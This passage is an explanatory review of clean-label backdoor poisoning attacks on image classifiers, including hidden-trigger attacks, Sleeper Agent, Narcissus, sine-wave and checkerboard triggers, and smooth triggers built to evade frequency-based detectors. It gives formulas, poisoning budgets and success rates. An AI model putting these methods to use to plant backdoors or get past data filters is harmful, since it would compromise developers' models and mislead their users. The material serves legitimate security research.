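The model had only five poisoned images to learn from, but this task is much easier than learning a pattern that has to work on any face. The test images were nearly identical to the poisoned ones, and DeepID fits its training set almost perfectly, with 99.94% accuracy, so it could succeed here by memorising one picture. Chen and colleagues repeated the test using their camera photographs as keys, again with complete success, but the test images were again noisy copies of the key. A real attacker would stand in front of the camera in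 different light and with a different expression, and the experiment provides little evidence about whether five copies of one photograph would be enough then.

### How few is 115?

The 115 poisoned images were only 0.02% of the 600,000 in the training set, but Chen and colleagues did not train on every image equally. Some people had many more photographs than others, so each epoch, or round of training, used 90 randomly drawn images for each of the 1,283 names, 115,470 in all. Training ran for 450 epochs.

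They do not say how the poisoned images entered this draw, which greatly affects how many of them the model saw in training. The poisoned images may have been added to the target person's other photographs. The average person had about 468, so 115 poisoned images would be about a fifth of the images under the target's name, and about 18 of the 90 drawn in each epoch. For a target with only 100 photographs, they would be more than half.

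Chen and colleagues may instead have added all the poisoned images to every epoch, on top of the draw. The experiments used 57, 115, 230, 577 and 1,154 poisoned images, which are 0.05%, 0.1%, 0.2%, 0.5% and 1% of the 115,470 images drawn for an epoch, rounded down. This suggests that they set the poisoning rate relative to an epoch, which hints that they added the images this way. If so, with 115 poisoned images, each epoch would also include 90 genuine images under the target's name, and 56% of the images under that name would be poisoned. With 1,154, the share would be 93%.

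In the attack on a single face, the five copies would have appeared about 430 times in total over the 450 epochs if they were sampled along with the other training images, and 2,250 times if all five were added to each epoch's sample.

Either way, 115 in 600,000 measures how much poisoned data the attacker has to add, which matters for getting caught, but it is a poor guide to how much the network needs to learn the trigger. *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks* needed only 75 images for the patch attack on CIFAR-10, and those were about 1.5% of the images with the target label, far below the share here under either reading. The low count in the face experiment therefore doesn't show that a blended trigger is easier to learn than a patch. The experiment does suggest that balancing a dataset by person, a sensible precaution when some people have few photographs, can help an attacker who targets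 one of those people.

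## Can a backdoor be planted when every training label looks right?

Blending makes the trigger hard to see but leaves the wrong labels in place. Tsipras and colleagues showed how a developer could use those labels to find poisoned images. They trained a classifier on 1,024 trusted images, then used it to compute the loss for each image in a 50,000-image training set that contained 100 poisoned images. Mislabelled images usually have a high loss, and the 300 images with the highest loss included about 20 of the poisoned ones. A random 300 would include fewer than one on average.

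An attacker may also have no control over the labels. He might post photographs online for a developer to collect, and the developer's staff would then label them correctly.

### Why the patch fails with correct labels

The simplest clean-label attack puts the patch only on images of the target class. Tsipras and colleagues tried this for each of CIFAR-10's ten classes, and it mostly failed. Even with the patch on 25% of the target class, or 1,250 images, the attack success rate passed 50% for only one class, whereas 75 images had been enough with wrong labels.

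A patch on correctly labelled images fails as a trigger because the model can already predict the label from the rest of the picture. With cross-entropy loss, the gradient on the score of an image's labelled class is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that class. This factor is 0.1 when p is 90% and 0.99 when p is 1%, about ten times as large. The model learns to link the patch to the label only through these gradients, so a patch on easy pictures has little effect. The dirty-label attack needs far fewer images because the model gives a wrong label, such as "truck" for a frog, a very low probability.

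Tsipras and colleagues therefore looked for ways to make a picture hard for a network while people still agreed with its label.

### Two ways to make a picture harder

One method uses a generative adversarial network (GAN), which learns to produce realistic images from lists of numbers. Each list is a point in the GAN's latent space, and moving from one point to another gradually changes the image, for instance from a frog into a horse.

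To poison a picture of a frog, x₁, the attacker picks a picture from another class, x₂, such as a horse. He then searches for the latent points from which the generator G best reproduces each picture:

z_i = argmin_z ‖x_i − G(z)‖₂

The double bars with a 2 stand for the distance between two images, which is the square root of the sum of the squared pixel differences. Next, the attacker moves part of the way from the frog's point to the horse's and generates a new picture there:

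x = G((1 − τ)z₁ + τz₂)

At τ = 0 the result is the GAN's copy of the frog, and at τ = 1 it is the copy of the horse. (Tsipras and colleagues print the two weights the other way round, but their pictures and their choice of τ fit this version.) The attacker adds the trigger to x and labels it "frog". Li, Ma and colleagues explain in *Deep Learning Backdoors* (2020) that τ must be large enough to make the frog's features useless to the model but small enough that a person still sees a frog.

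The other method uses adversarial perturbations, the kind of change that produces an adversarial example. The attacker takes a classifier of his own, with weights θ, and looks for the altered image that gives it the highest loss on the correct label y:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y, θ), over all x′ with ‖x′ − x‖_p ≤ ε

The limit ε controls how far the image may move from the original, and p sets the distance measure. Tsipras and colleagues found the change with projected gradient descent, which takes many small steps towards a higher loss and brings the image back whenever it exceeds the limit. Here the change makes an image hard to learn during training, instead of fooling a finished model. The attacker can do this without access to the developer's model because changes that fool one classifier often fool others too.

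Larger changes made both attacks stronger but the labels less believable. Tsipras and colleagues chose τ = 0.2 for interpolation and ε = 300, with p = 2, for perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 numbers, so a perturbation of size 300 spread evenly would shift each number by about 5 levels out of 255. At these settings, every image they inspected still matched its label.

### Results on CIFAR-10

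With 75 perturbed images (1.5% of the target class), the attack succeeded more than 50% of the time for half of the ten classes. The plain patch with correct labels had no real effect with fewer than 300 images.

The perturbed images were also harder to detect with the loss filter. Tsipras and colleagues added 300 of them to a training set and inspected the 20 with the highest loss, and none was clearly mislabelled. In *UltraClean*, Zhao and Lao (2023) likewise found that two widely used data filters worked against dirty-label attacks but not clean-label ones.

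Clean accuracy stayed at 92% for models trained with data augmentation and 87% for those trained without it. Data augmentation randomly flips, crops or otherwise alters the training images to add variety. Accuracy fell only when the attacker poisoned all 5,000 images of the target class. The model then had no clean examples of that class to learn from, so it relied entirely on the trigger and misclassified the class's clean test images. Losing a whole class would lower overall accuracy by about nine points, which most developers would notice.

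Tsipras and colleagues also tested a weaker attacker, who computed the perturbations on a different type of network trained on CINIC-10, a separate dataset with the same ten classes. This attack was less successful but still clearly beat the plain patch. An attacker without a GAN could mix the pixels of two pictures, which also beat the plain patch but did worse than the GAN.

### Faint triggers, flips and crops

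The black-and-white corner pattern is still easy to see on a correctly labelled image. Tsipras and colleagues made it fainter by brightening the image's pixels where the pattern is white and darkening them where it is black, by 16, 32 or 64 levels, instead of replacing them. With "dog" as the target, the fainter patterns failed with 75 poisoned images but worked with 300 or more.

Data augmentation made the ordinary corner trigger almost useless. A crop can cut the corner off and a flip moves the pattern to the other side, so the model often doesn't see the trigger where the attacker put it. Tsipras and colleagues then put a copy in all four corners, mirrored so that a flip leaves the pattern unchanged. With this trigger, augmentation made the attack more successful. They suggest that flips and crops make the ordinary task harder, which encourages the model to rely on the trigger. This fits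 their general explanation, but they did not test it separately.

The next attack combined perturbed images, data augmentation and a faint four-corner trigger with an amplitude of 16 pixel-intensity levels. It worked with at least 300 poisoned images. As with blended triggers, using a stronger trigger at test time helped a lot. Wherever the faint trigger succeeded more than 20% of the time, the full-strength trigger succeeded nearly every time.

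### Evidence for the hard-example explanation

If the attack works because the poisoned images are hard to recognise, the model should classify them correctly only when the trigger is there. Tsipras and colleagues tracked the loss on 300 poisoned images of cars during training. With the trigger, the loss was about as low as on clean images, and often lower. When they removed the trigger from the same images, the loss stayed high throughout training.

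This is good evidence, because a network of this kind can usually fit nearly all of its training images. This one was trained on each poisoned car about 100 times and still hadn't learned to recognise most of them without the trigger. The evidence would have been stronger with a comparison model trained on the perturbed images without any trigger, to show whether the network learns them when it can't rely on the trigger instead.

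In another experiment, adding a little random noise to pictures of dogs before adding the trigger made the attack more successful, but adding a lot made it fail. Very noisy pictures are the hardest to recognise, so making pictures hard to recognise is not enough on its own for the attack to work.

Tsipras and colleagues think this also explains why perturbation worked better than interpolation. Interpolated images tend to be blurry, with few strong features of any class, so a model can classify them correctly by learning only a weak link between the trigger and the target label. When the attacker adds the trigger to a sharp photograph of, say, a cat at test time, the cat's features outweigh that link. A perturbed image contains features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn a link strong enough to override them.

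As a made-up example, let D again be the target label's score minus the score of its strongest rival, and suppose the trigger adds a fixed amount to D. If D is 0 on a blurry training image without the trigger, adding 1 is enough to get the label right. On a perturbed training image, D might be −4, so training has to raise the trigger's contribution above 4. When the trigger is then added to an ordinary photograph of a cat with a D of −3, only the model trained on perturbed images will call it a frog.

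### The attack under stricter rules

The attack was much less successful under other conditions. In *Just How Toxic is Data Poisoning?*, Schwarzschild, Goldblum and colleagues (2020) first reproduced it in a set-up close to the original, with 500 perturbed images and no data augmentation, and it succeeded in 86% of trials. They then tested several attacks under the same rules. The attacker could still poison 500 CIFAR-10 images, but could not change any pixel value by more than 8 levels, even under the trigger. The developer used flips and crops, and the researchers averaged the results over three widely used network designs. This attack's success rate fell to 1%, roughly what ordinary misclassification might produce.

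The two sets of results are compatible. The benchmark's limit of 8 levels is half the strength of the faintest trigger that Tsipras and colleagues tried. Its rules also allowed only one five-by-five patch, whereas Tsipras and colleagues had needed the trigger in all four corners to withstand augmentation. The benchmark still shows that the attack depends on a trigger that a careful person might notice in the training images.

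### Keeping the trigger out of the training data

Saha, Subramanya and Pirsiavash (2019), in *Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attacks*, kept the trigger out of the training images altogether. They assumed that the attacker has the same network the developer downloads, and that the developer retrains only its last layer.

Suppose the attacker wants cars with a sticker to be classified as dogs. He starts with a photograph of a dog, t, and a photograph of a car with the sticker on it, s̃. He then alters the dog photograph slightly to get a poisoned image, z, that solves

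minimise ‖f(z) − f(s̃)‖₂², with no pixel of z more than 16 levels from t

Here f is the network's output just before the last layer, a list of numbers called features. A person sees a dog in z, but its features are close to those of the car with the sticker. The last layer receives only the features, so labeling z "dog" affects that layer much as labeling the car "dog" would. The attack therefore acts like a dirty-label attack on the last layer, even though the images' labels look right.

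The backdoor also has to work on cars and trigger positions that the attacker didn't use when making the poisoned images. So at each step, Saha and colleagues drew new source photographs, placed the trigger at random, and matched each poisoned image to a triggered photograph with similar features.

The experiments used ten random pairs of ImageNet classes, with a classifier that only had to tell the two classes apart. The trigger covered less than 2% of the picture, and 100 poisoned images were added to 800 clean ones of the target class. Accuracy on triggered images fell from 98.7% to 43.7%, while clean accuracy was 98.2%. A dirty-label patch attack with the same number of poisoned images lowered accuracy on triggered images to 42.4%. A two-class classifier would be right half the time by guessing, so neither attack controlled the answer reliably.

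With 20 classes, the attack succeeded 69.3% of the time when the attacker chose a single source class, and 30.7% when the triggered image could come from any other class. Retraining more layers also weakened the attack, because the features change and no longer match as closely as the attacker made them. In a version that used features from an earlier layer, accuracy on triggered images rose from 50.4% when only the last layer was retrained to 64.6% when the last three were. When Schwarzschild and colleagues trained networks from scratch on poisoned images, the attack succeeded in only 2.67% of trials.

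### Matching the direction of training

*Sleeper Agent* (Souri, Fowl and colleagues, 2021) made a hidden trigger work on networks trained from scratch. It matched the images' effect on training rather than their features, because a new network will not share those features.

The attacker trains a stand-in for the developer's model, called a surrogate. He computes the gradient that would teach it the backdoor directly, using triggered images of the source class with the target label. Call this g_adv. He also computes g_train, the gradient from the poisoned images with their correct labels. He then adjusts the poisoned images, within 16 levels per pixel value, to minimise

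A = 1 − (g_train · g_adv) / (‖g_train‖ ‖g_adv‖)

The fraction is the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. A is 0 when they point the same way and 1 when they are at right angles. If A is small, training on the harmless-looking images moves the weights in nearly the same direction as training on mislabelled images with a visible trigger.

Souri and colleagues added two steps to gradient matching. They poisoned the images with the largest gradients, which affect training most, and they retrained the surrogate several times on the poisoned data, because the developer's model will also change as it learns from that data. On CIFAR-10, gradient matching with the trigger in random positions succeeded 33.95% of the time. Adding both steps raised this to 85.27% with 500 poisoned images, which made up 1% of the training set and 10% of the target class. Clean accuracy fell by only 0.15 points.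 With 50 poisoned images, the success rate was 24.71%.

They also ran the two older attacks under the same limits. Sleeper Agent succeeded 80.47% of the time on average across three network designs, compared with 4.09% for the hidden-trigger attack and 3.66% for the label-consistent attack. These results agree with the earlier benchmark, but the two studies are not fully independent because Micah Goldblum and Tom Goldstein worked on both.

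On ImageNet the attack succeeded 44% of the time with 0.05% of the training set poisoned. An average ImageNet class is only 0.1% of the set, so the attacker would have to alter about half of the target class. The attack works only on one chosen source class, and it depends on a good surrogate. When Souri and colleagues prepared the images on one network design and the developer used another, success fell to about 30%. Using several other designs as surrogates raised it to 53.6%.

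In most tests the poisoned images belonged to the target class, but the method doesn't require this. With 500 poisoned images drawn from all classes, each correctly labeled, the attack still succeeded 41.9% of the time. A developer who suspects a particular target label therefore can't rely on checking only the images with that label.

### A trigger made from the target class

All these attacks use a trigger unrelated to the target class and need information about the other classes. Zeng, Pan and colleagues (2022) asked in *Narcissus* what an attacker could do with only pictures of the target class and public images of a similar kind. Someone who contributes photographs of himself to a face-recognition dataset is in roughly this position, since he doesn't know who else is in it.

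Their attacker trains a surrogate on the public images and briefly retrains it on the target class. He then searches for a single pattern, δ, that makes the surrogate more confident about every picture of the target class:

δ* = argmin_δ Σ L(f_sur(x + δ), t), with no value of δ above 16 levels in size

The sum runs over the target-class pictures x, f_sur is the surrogate, and t is the target label. The attacker adds δ to a few of these pictures and leaves their labels unchanged. At test time, the attacker adds a version of δ three times as strong to any chosen image.

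Zeng and colleagues compared the attack with older ones on CIFAR-10, on PubFig (photographs of 83 public figures) and on TinyImageNet. The attack success rates, in per cent, were:

| Attack | Labels | CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images | PubFig, 3 poisoned images | TinyImageNet, 50 poisoned images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | Wrong | 88.12 | 0.00 | 0.39 |
| Patch | Correct | 2.60 | 0.00 | 0.23 |
| Blended | Wrong | 77.99 | 30.17 | 0.47 |
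| Blended | Correct | 1.40 | 1.55 | 0.52 |
| Label-consistent | Correct | 3.21 | 0.15 | 1.72 |
| Narcissus | Correct | 97.36 | 99.89 | 85.81 |

Twenty-five images are 0.05% of the CIFAR-10 training set and 0.5% of the target class. The low figure for the label-consistent attack is unsurprising because even its original version needed 75 images for partial success. Narcissus also beat the dirty-label attacks, though its attacker knew much less than most of the other attackers. When Zeng and colleagues trained the surrogate only on public images, the attack still succeeded 85.88% of the time.

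The older clean-label attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time on CIFAR-10 when Zeng and colleagues poisoned 70% of the target class. But the model's accuracy on clean images of that class fell from 94% to about 85%, while every other class stayed above 89%, and a developer who compares the classes could notice the drop. Narcissus succeeded almost every time with 0.5% of the class poisoned, and left accuracy on clean images of that class largely unchanged.

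A network probably needs hard pictures only when it has to learn an arbitrary pattern, such as a black-and-white square. This would explain why Narcissus works even though its pattern, δ, makes the poisoned pictures easier to recognise. The pattern concentrates features that classifiers already treat as signs of the target class, so a few examples may be enough to strengthen the link. In this respect it resembles a universal adversarial perturbation, which works on unpoisoned models. Zeng and colleagues report a success rate of 0.44% for a clean CIFAR-10 model. If they measured it with the Narcissus trigger at full test strength, the poisoned images caused nearly all of the effect.

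### Poisoning generated images

Developers with few photographs now often use image generators to make more, which gives attackers another chance to plant a backdoor. In *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation*, Xiang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied an attacker who controls this step and found that most earlier clean-label attacks were weaker on generated pictures. The average success rate of COMBAT, a 2024 attack that trains a network to produce its triggers, fell from 22.70% to 7.86%.

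Their explanation is close to that of Tsipras and colleagues. They added triggers to target-class images and measured how much confidence a clean model still had in the correct label. High confidence means the picture is still easy to classify, so training does little to make the model learn the trigger. Across ten ImageNet classes, average confidence was 0.33 for real pictures and 0.45 for generated ones.

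Xiang and colleagues therefore put the trigger into the generator's latent space. Their generator, Stable Diffusion, makes a picture by removing noise from a latent image in steps. Partway through, the attack changes the latent image z_t to

z_t′ = (1 + w)z_t + b

The attacker trains w and b beforehand so that a surrogate classifier gives the resulting pictures the target label. The remaining steps make the change look like ordinary detail. With 20% of the target class poisoned, the attack succeeded 71.74% of the time on average over six small datasets, ranging from 39.91% on a set of 196 car models to 98.27% on a reduced CIFAR-10.

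The best earlier attack, Narcissus on real pictures, averaged 25.31%. It reached only 6.93% on the reduced CIFAR-10, which has 100 real images per class instead of 5,000, so part of the gap may come from the small datasets and the strict limits on visibility. The confidence measure doesn't explain all of the results. On a set of pet photographs, it was nearly the same for real and generated pictures (0.29 and 0.30), but COMBAT's success rate fell from 18.08% to 4.40%.

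The poisoned pictures were hard to spot. Xiang and colleagues told 20 people what triggers typically look like and asked them to find the one poisoned picture in each group of five. They chose wrongly 80.22% of the time, compared with the 80% expected from random guessing.

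## What did faint signals spread across the image add?

One way to make a classifier learn a trigger from correctly labelled images is to make those images harder to classify. In February 2019, Barni and colleagues tried a simpler method, in which they added the same faint brightness pattern to some of the target class's training images and changed nothing else. The attacker doesn't need to have a model or know anything about the developer's network. He also doesn't have to decide in advance which classes to attack, because he poisons only target-class images and can add the pattern to any picture at test time.

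### A ramp and a wave

The poisoned image is x + v, where x is the original and v is the signal. Unlike blending, this adds the same amount to a given pixel in every photograph, except where the result would go below 0 or above 255.

For MNIST digits, the main signal was a ramp:

v(i, j) = jΔ/m

Here i is the row, j is the column counted from the left, m is the number of columns and Δ is the trigger strength. An MNIST image has 28 columns, so at Δ = 30 the ramp adds about 1 level in the leftmost column, 15 in the middle and 30 at the right edge.

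For traffic signs it was a sine wave:

v(i, j) = Δ sin(2πjf/m)

Here f is the number of complete waves across the image. With f = 6 and a width of 32 pixels, each wave is about 5.3 pixels long. With Δ = 20, the changes in the first eight columns, rounded to whole levels, are +18, +14, −8, −20, −8, +14, +18 and 0. The next eight have the same values with opposite signs, then the pattern repeats. The changes are the same in every row, so the image gets six lighter and six darker vertical stripes, equally strong in red, green and blue. Barni and colleagues call the result almost invisible.

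The signals were chosen to suit the images. MNIST digits have a nearly uniform dark background, so a slight brightness gradient is hard to see but easy for a network to detect. Traffic-sign photographs are full of texture, and tests confirmed that the network had trouble detecting a gradient in them. Many ordinary photographs also already contain a gradient from uneven lighting, which probably made the added one a poor clue.

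These signals are faint at each pixel but not small overall. Their total size can be measured as the square root of the summed squared changes. The sine wave changes the 3,072 values of a 32-pixel colour image by a root mean square of about 14 levels, which gives a total size of about 784. A three-by-three patch that moves each of its 27 values by 128 levels has a total size of about 665. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), a later review from the same research group, describes both signals as "pretty strong".

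### Sufficient but not necessary

Barni and colleagues wanted the signal v to be sufficient but not necessary for the network f to choose the target class t. Adding v to a picture x of any class should give f(x + v) = t, but the network should still recognise clean pictures of the target class.

The attacker has to poison enough of the class for the network to learn the signal, but not so much that the network relies on the signal and fails to learn what the class looks like. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* gives a 2018 example of poisoning too much, in which Alberti and colleagues set the blue value of one pixel to zero in every training image of the target class. The network then needed the altered pixel to recognize the class and could not classify clean images of it. The label-consistent attack had the same problem when the attacker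 poisoned a whole CIFAR-10 class. Barni's group poisoned between 20% and 40% of the class, which leaves most of it clean.

### Digits

Barni and colleagues trained a network with four convolutional layers on MNIST, which has about 6,000 training images of each digit. They added a ramp of strength 30 to part of one class, then tested with ramps of strength 30, 40, 60 and 80. The attack success rates at the weakest and strongest test settings, in per cent, were:

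| Target digit | 20% of class, test 30 | 20%, test 80 | 30%, test 30 | 30%, test 80 | 40%, test 30 | 40%, test 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 77 | 93 | 71 | 92 | 85 | 97 |
| 4 | 23 | 44 | 67 | 90 | 69 | 92 |
| 7 | 28 | 55 | 49 | 87 | 70 | 90 |
| 9 | 67 | 89 | 73 | 92 | 91 | 99 |

With 20% of the target class poisoned and the signal equally strong in training and at test, the attack worked on 77% of images when the target was 2 but only 23% when it was 4. The same signal can therefore work much better for one target class than for another, though some of the difference may be chance. For the digit 2, poisoning more images lowered the success rate from 77% to 71%, which suggests that results vary by at least a few points between training runs. For the digit 4, poisoning more images raised it from 23% to 67%. The attack could need more than 20% of the class poisoned to work well for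 that digit, or the run at 20% could have been unlucky.

Strengthening the test signal helped more consistently, raising success for every digit and poisoning rate, as it had for blended triggers. But with 20% of the 4s poisoned, a ramp of 80 made the network classify only 44% of images as a 4, so extra strength couldn't make up for an association the network had barely learned. The attack weakened quickly at poisoning rates below 20%.

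Clean accuracy stayed above 97%, compared with 99% for the network without poisoning. The main drawback for the attacker is the number of images that must be poisoned. Poisoning 20% of one digit's images means changing 1,200 images, or 2% of the whole training set. Barni and colleagues estimate that their attack needs to poison a share of images about ten times as large as attacks that use wrong labels.

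They also planted two backdoors in one network, with a ramp for the digit 5 and a triangle for the digit 9. The triangle rises like the ramp to the middle of the image and then falls. Both backdoors worked, although the network sometimes confused the two targets on images with the ramp. This isn't surprising, since the two signals are identical in the left half.

### Traffic signs

The traffic-sign tests used the 16 largest classes of GTSRB, with about 1,000 training images each, and LeNet-5, a small standard network. Barni and colleagues added the sine wave to 20% of the target class's training images, at strength 20. They tried four target classes and tested each with the sine wave at four strengths. The attack's success rate rose from 26% at the weakest test strength to 78% at the strongest for one danger sign, and from 52% to 93% for a prohibition sign. Accuracy on clean signs stayed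 above 95% in every class.

These success rates are averages over only the seven easiest to attack of the 15 non-target classes. If the attack never worked on the other eight, the averages over all 15 would be 43% instead of 93%, and 36% instead of 78%, so the true averages lie somewhere between those figures.

When the target was the 50 km/h sign, other speed-limit signs were generally the easiest to attack. A linear classifier suggests why. Let D again be the target label's score minus the true label's score. Adding the signal gives

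D(x + v) = D(x) + w · v

where w is the difference between the two labels' weights. The shift w · v grows in proportion to the signal's strength. Suppose a wave of strength 20 adds 3 to D. That is enough for a 30 km/h sign with a D of −2, but a warning triangle with a D of −8 would need a strength above 53. This also fits the group's conclusion that the network had learned the signal, but that the signal often had to be rather strong at test time to change the answer.

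Zhao and Lao reran the attack with each traffic-sign class as the target in turn. They poisoned 30% of the target class with the same wave and tested at strength 80. For the ten targets where the attack worked best, the success rate ranged from 17.38% to 74.16% and averaged about 55%. The attack works, but much less reliably than in the best results from the original paper.

A network can also learn separate backdoors for waves of different frequency. Barni and colleagues poisoned one class with a wave that had six cycles across the image and another class with a wave that had three. Each wave mostly caused the network to predict the class it had been used to poison. At a test strength of 60, the success rates were 90% for the six-cycle wave and 67% for the three-cycle wave, again over the seven easiest classes.

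Others soon looked for less artificial signals. *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* describes Refool, a 2020 attack that adds imitation reflections like those in photos taken through window glass. With 20% of the target class poisoned, it succeeded 91% of the time on a task where Barni's attack succeeded 73% of the time. In 2019, Bhalerao and colleagues adapted the sine-wave trigger to video by varying the average brightness from frame to frame. With 3% of the training data poisoned and wrongly labelled, it fooled a detector of replayed face videos about 70% of the time. Cropping or tilting the picture has little effect on this trigger because the pattern is in how the brightness changes over time.

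### Looking at triggers as frequencies

A sine wave is the simplest case of a more general idea, since any image can be written as a sum of waves. Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021), in *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, used this to compare triggers that look nothing alike. (Yi Zeng later led the work on Narcissus too.) They applied the discrete cosine transform, which JPEG compression also uses. For an image g that is N pixels wide and high, it computes

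F(k, l) = c Σ g(x, y) cos[π(x + ½)k/N] cos[π(y + ½)l/N]

The sum runs over all pixels (x, y), and c is a scaling factor that depends on k and l. F(k, l) measures how much of the image consists of a wave with k half-cycles across and l half-cycles down. Low values of k and l correspond to gradual changes, and high values correspond to sharp differences between neighbouring pixels.

Photographs consist mostly of low frequencies, because brightness and colour usually change gradually. Zeng and colleagues averaged the spectra of 10,000 CIFAR-10 images and of 1,000 PubFig faces, with and without triggers. All eight triggers they tested, including the BadNets white square, the blended Hello Kitty and two nearly invisible perturbations, left clear traces at high frequencies.

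A small patch leaves traces because its sharp edges and narrow shape take many high-frequency waves to build. Blending two unrelated pictures leaves traces because neighbouring pixels differ more than they would in either picture. Triggers made with a GAN leave traces because the network enlarges small images.

Barni's signals were not among the eight, but the formula shows roughly where they would appear. The ramp lies almost entirely at the lowest frequencies. Six full waves across 32 pixels are 12 half-cycles, so the sine wave's energy is concentrated around k = 12 on a scale that runs to 31. Neither signal should add much at the highest frequencies, where the other triggers were detectable.

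Zeng and colleagues then built a detector that uses these traces. They trained a network on the spectra of clean images and of images altered with random blocks, noise, shadows and blends, but not with any of the real triggers. It detected 98.5% of triggered images on average. For the white square on CIFAR-10 it detected 90.5%, while a version that used pixels instead of spectra detected 1.38%.

False alarms make the detector less useful for cleaning a training set. The published accuracies imply that it wrongly flagged about 2.3% of clean CIFAR-10 images. At that rate, in a set of 50,000 images with 100 poisoned, it would flag about 1,150 clean images and about 90 poisoned ones. A detector trained on CIFAR-10 and used on traffic signs flagged about 63% of the clean signs. Further training with 100 clean traffic-sign images reduced this to about 17%, but the detector then missed more than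 half of the blended triggers.

### Smoother triggers

An attacker who knows about such a detector can avoid high frequencies. Zeng and colleagues tried blurring random patches and photographs, but these made poor triggers, with an average success rate of 75.54% and clean accuracy of 76.29%, about nine points below normal. So they searched for a smooth trigger. At each step, they used a trained classifier's gradients to find a change that pushed images towards a target label, blurred that change and added it to the trigger. Their target label was whichever wrong label the trigger tended to produce.

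When 10% of the CIFAR-10 training images carried this trigger and the target label, the attack succeeded 97.25% of the time, and clean accuracy fell by only about one point. After one pass through the training data, the attack already worked about 95% of the time, while accuracy on the training images was still below 30%.

On traffic signs, the frequency detector caught only 55.31% of images with the smooth trigger, compared with more than 92% for every other trigger tested. Further training on smooth triggers raised its detection rate for them to 85.53%. Zeng and colleagues also tried a tool that scores how likely a whole model is to contain a backdoor. The chance that it scored a backdoored model above a clean one was 0.078, compared with 0.5 for guessing, so it usually ranked the two in the wrong order. Adding models with smooth triggers to its training raised the figure to 0.694. The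 detectors had learned what earlier triggers looked like, and a different kind of trigger could get past them until they were trained on examples of it.

Later attackers designed their triggers directly as changes to an image's frequencies. *Check Your Other Door! Creating Backdoor Attacks in the Frequency Domain* (2021) alters the frequencies to which the model is most sensitive, and criticises earlier smooth triggers as still visible. *Low-Frequency Black-Box Backdoor Attack via Evolutionary Algorithm* (2024) searches for a few frequencies to change and how much to change each, with a penalty on the total change. The transform from pixels to frequencies preserves distances, so the penalty also limits the change to the pixels.

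### Which signal is best?

Barni and colleagues left it to future work to find the best signal, one both effective and hard to see. *Checkerboard* derives an answer from the statistics of natural images. The poisoned images of a class differ in most ways but all share the trigger. A network should learn the trigger more easily if ordinary images seldom vary in the same way.

To make this precise, take any weighted sum of an image's pixels, with weights w. Adding the trigger shifts the average of this sum without changing its spread. The squared shift, divided by the combined variance of clean and triggered images, measures how well the sum separates the two groups. The best choice of w gives

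S = (α²/2) δᵀΣ⁻¹δ

Here δ is the pattern, with values between −1 and 1, and α is its strength. Σ is the covariance matrix, which gives how much each pixel varies and how closely pixels vary together. S is largest when the pattern follows directions in which natural images vary little. Flynn and colleagues prove that this kind of pattern is the most effective for simple models.

For example, suppose two neighbouring pixels each have a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.9, since neighbours usually look alike. Brightening both by one unit gives δᵀΣ⁻¹δ = 2/1.9, or about 1.05. Brightening one and darkening the other by one unit gives 2/0.1, or 20. The two changes are equally large, but the second is 19 times as distinctive by this measure because neighbouring pixels rarely vary in opposite directions.

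An attacker without access to the images can't compute Σ, so *Checkerboard* assumes only that each pixel resembles the ones above, below and beside it. It also restricts the pattern to changes in brightness that are the same in all three colours. The attacker then has to maximise

λ Σ (gᵢ − gⱼ)² + β Σ gᵢ²

where the first sum runs over pairs of neighbouring pixels, the second over all pixels, and λ and β are positive constants. Each g lies between −1 and 1, so a pair contributes most when one pixel is 1 and the other −1. A checkerboard of single pixels does this for every pair at once. It and its negative are the only best patterns, whatever the values of λ and β.

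Barni's wave is a weak trigger by this measure. When the patterns are scaled to the same peak strength, the average squared difference between neighbouring pixels is about 0.31 for the wave, compared with 4 for the checkerboard. It is far lower still for the ramp.

On CIFAR-10, the attack succeeded 95.72% of the time with a trigger of 10 brightness levels and 20 poisoned images (0.04% of the training set and 0.4% of the target class). A model trained on clean data gave the target label for at most 5.20% of triggered images, so the poisoning caused nearly all of the effect. With a single poisoned image, the success rate was 74.41%. Success also depended much less on the target class than it had with the ramp, ranging from 90.35% to 96.78% across the ten classes.

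On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, a trigger of 16 levels succeeded 83.76% of the time with 0.4% of the training set poisoned. This meant poisoning 520 of the target class's 1,300 images, or 40%, matching the largest share Barni's group used. With 460 poisoned images, the success rate was only 59.23%. The trigger evidently competes with more visual content in larger, more detailed pictures.

At the same small CIFAR-10 budget, the sine wave succeeded 0.36% of the time. That comparison is harsh because the wave had half its published strength and far fewer poisoned images than its inventors intended. With 500 poisoned images at its published setting, it reached 92.5%. The figures for other rivals also need some caution, since *Checkerboard* reports 50.1% for Narcissus with 500 poisoned images, while the original Narcissus paper reports 97.36% with only 25.

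### Does distinctiveness explain the result?

A better test of the theory compares different patterns on CIFAR-10, all at the same strength and with 20 poisoned images. The values in the middle column below follow from each pattern's definition and can be at most 4.

| Pattern | Average squared difference between neighbours | Attack success rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.7 | 0.64 |
| Random black and white pixels | 2 | 4.15 |
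| Checkerboard of two-by-two blocks | 1.9 | 33.93 |
| Horizontal stripes, one pixel wide | 2 | 58.44 |
| Vertical stripes, one pixel wide | 2 | 84.01 |
| Checkerboard of single pixels | 4 | 95.72 |

The theory correctly predicts which pattern works best. But the four patterns in the middle have almost the same score, and their success rates run from 4% to 84%, so contrast between neighbours can't be the whole explanation. Regular repetition probably matters too, because a convolutional network slides the same small filters over the whole image, and a filter that responds to a stripe in one place will respond to it everywhere. Random pixels have no such repeated pattern. Consistent with this, two transformer networks, which rely less on sliding filters, learned the checkerboard less well, with success rates of 50.23% and 35.77%. *Checkerboard* offers another explanation, that transformers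 need more training data than CIFAR-10 provides.

Another result is more direct evidence that distinctiveness alone doesn't make a trigger effective. *Checkerboard* also estimated Σ from all 50,000 training images and searched for the pattern with the highest S. When the search could change red, green and blue separately, the resulting trigger succeeded only 10.23% of the time. When it had to change all three together, the resulting trigger looked like a slightly irregular checkerboard and succeeded 93.48% of the time. Rare colour combinations stand out statistically, but the network evidently didn't learn them as easily as changes in brightness.

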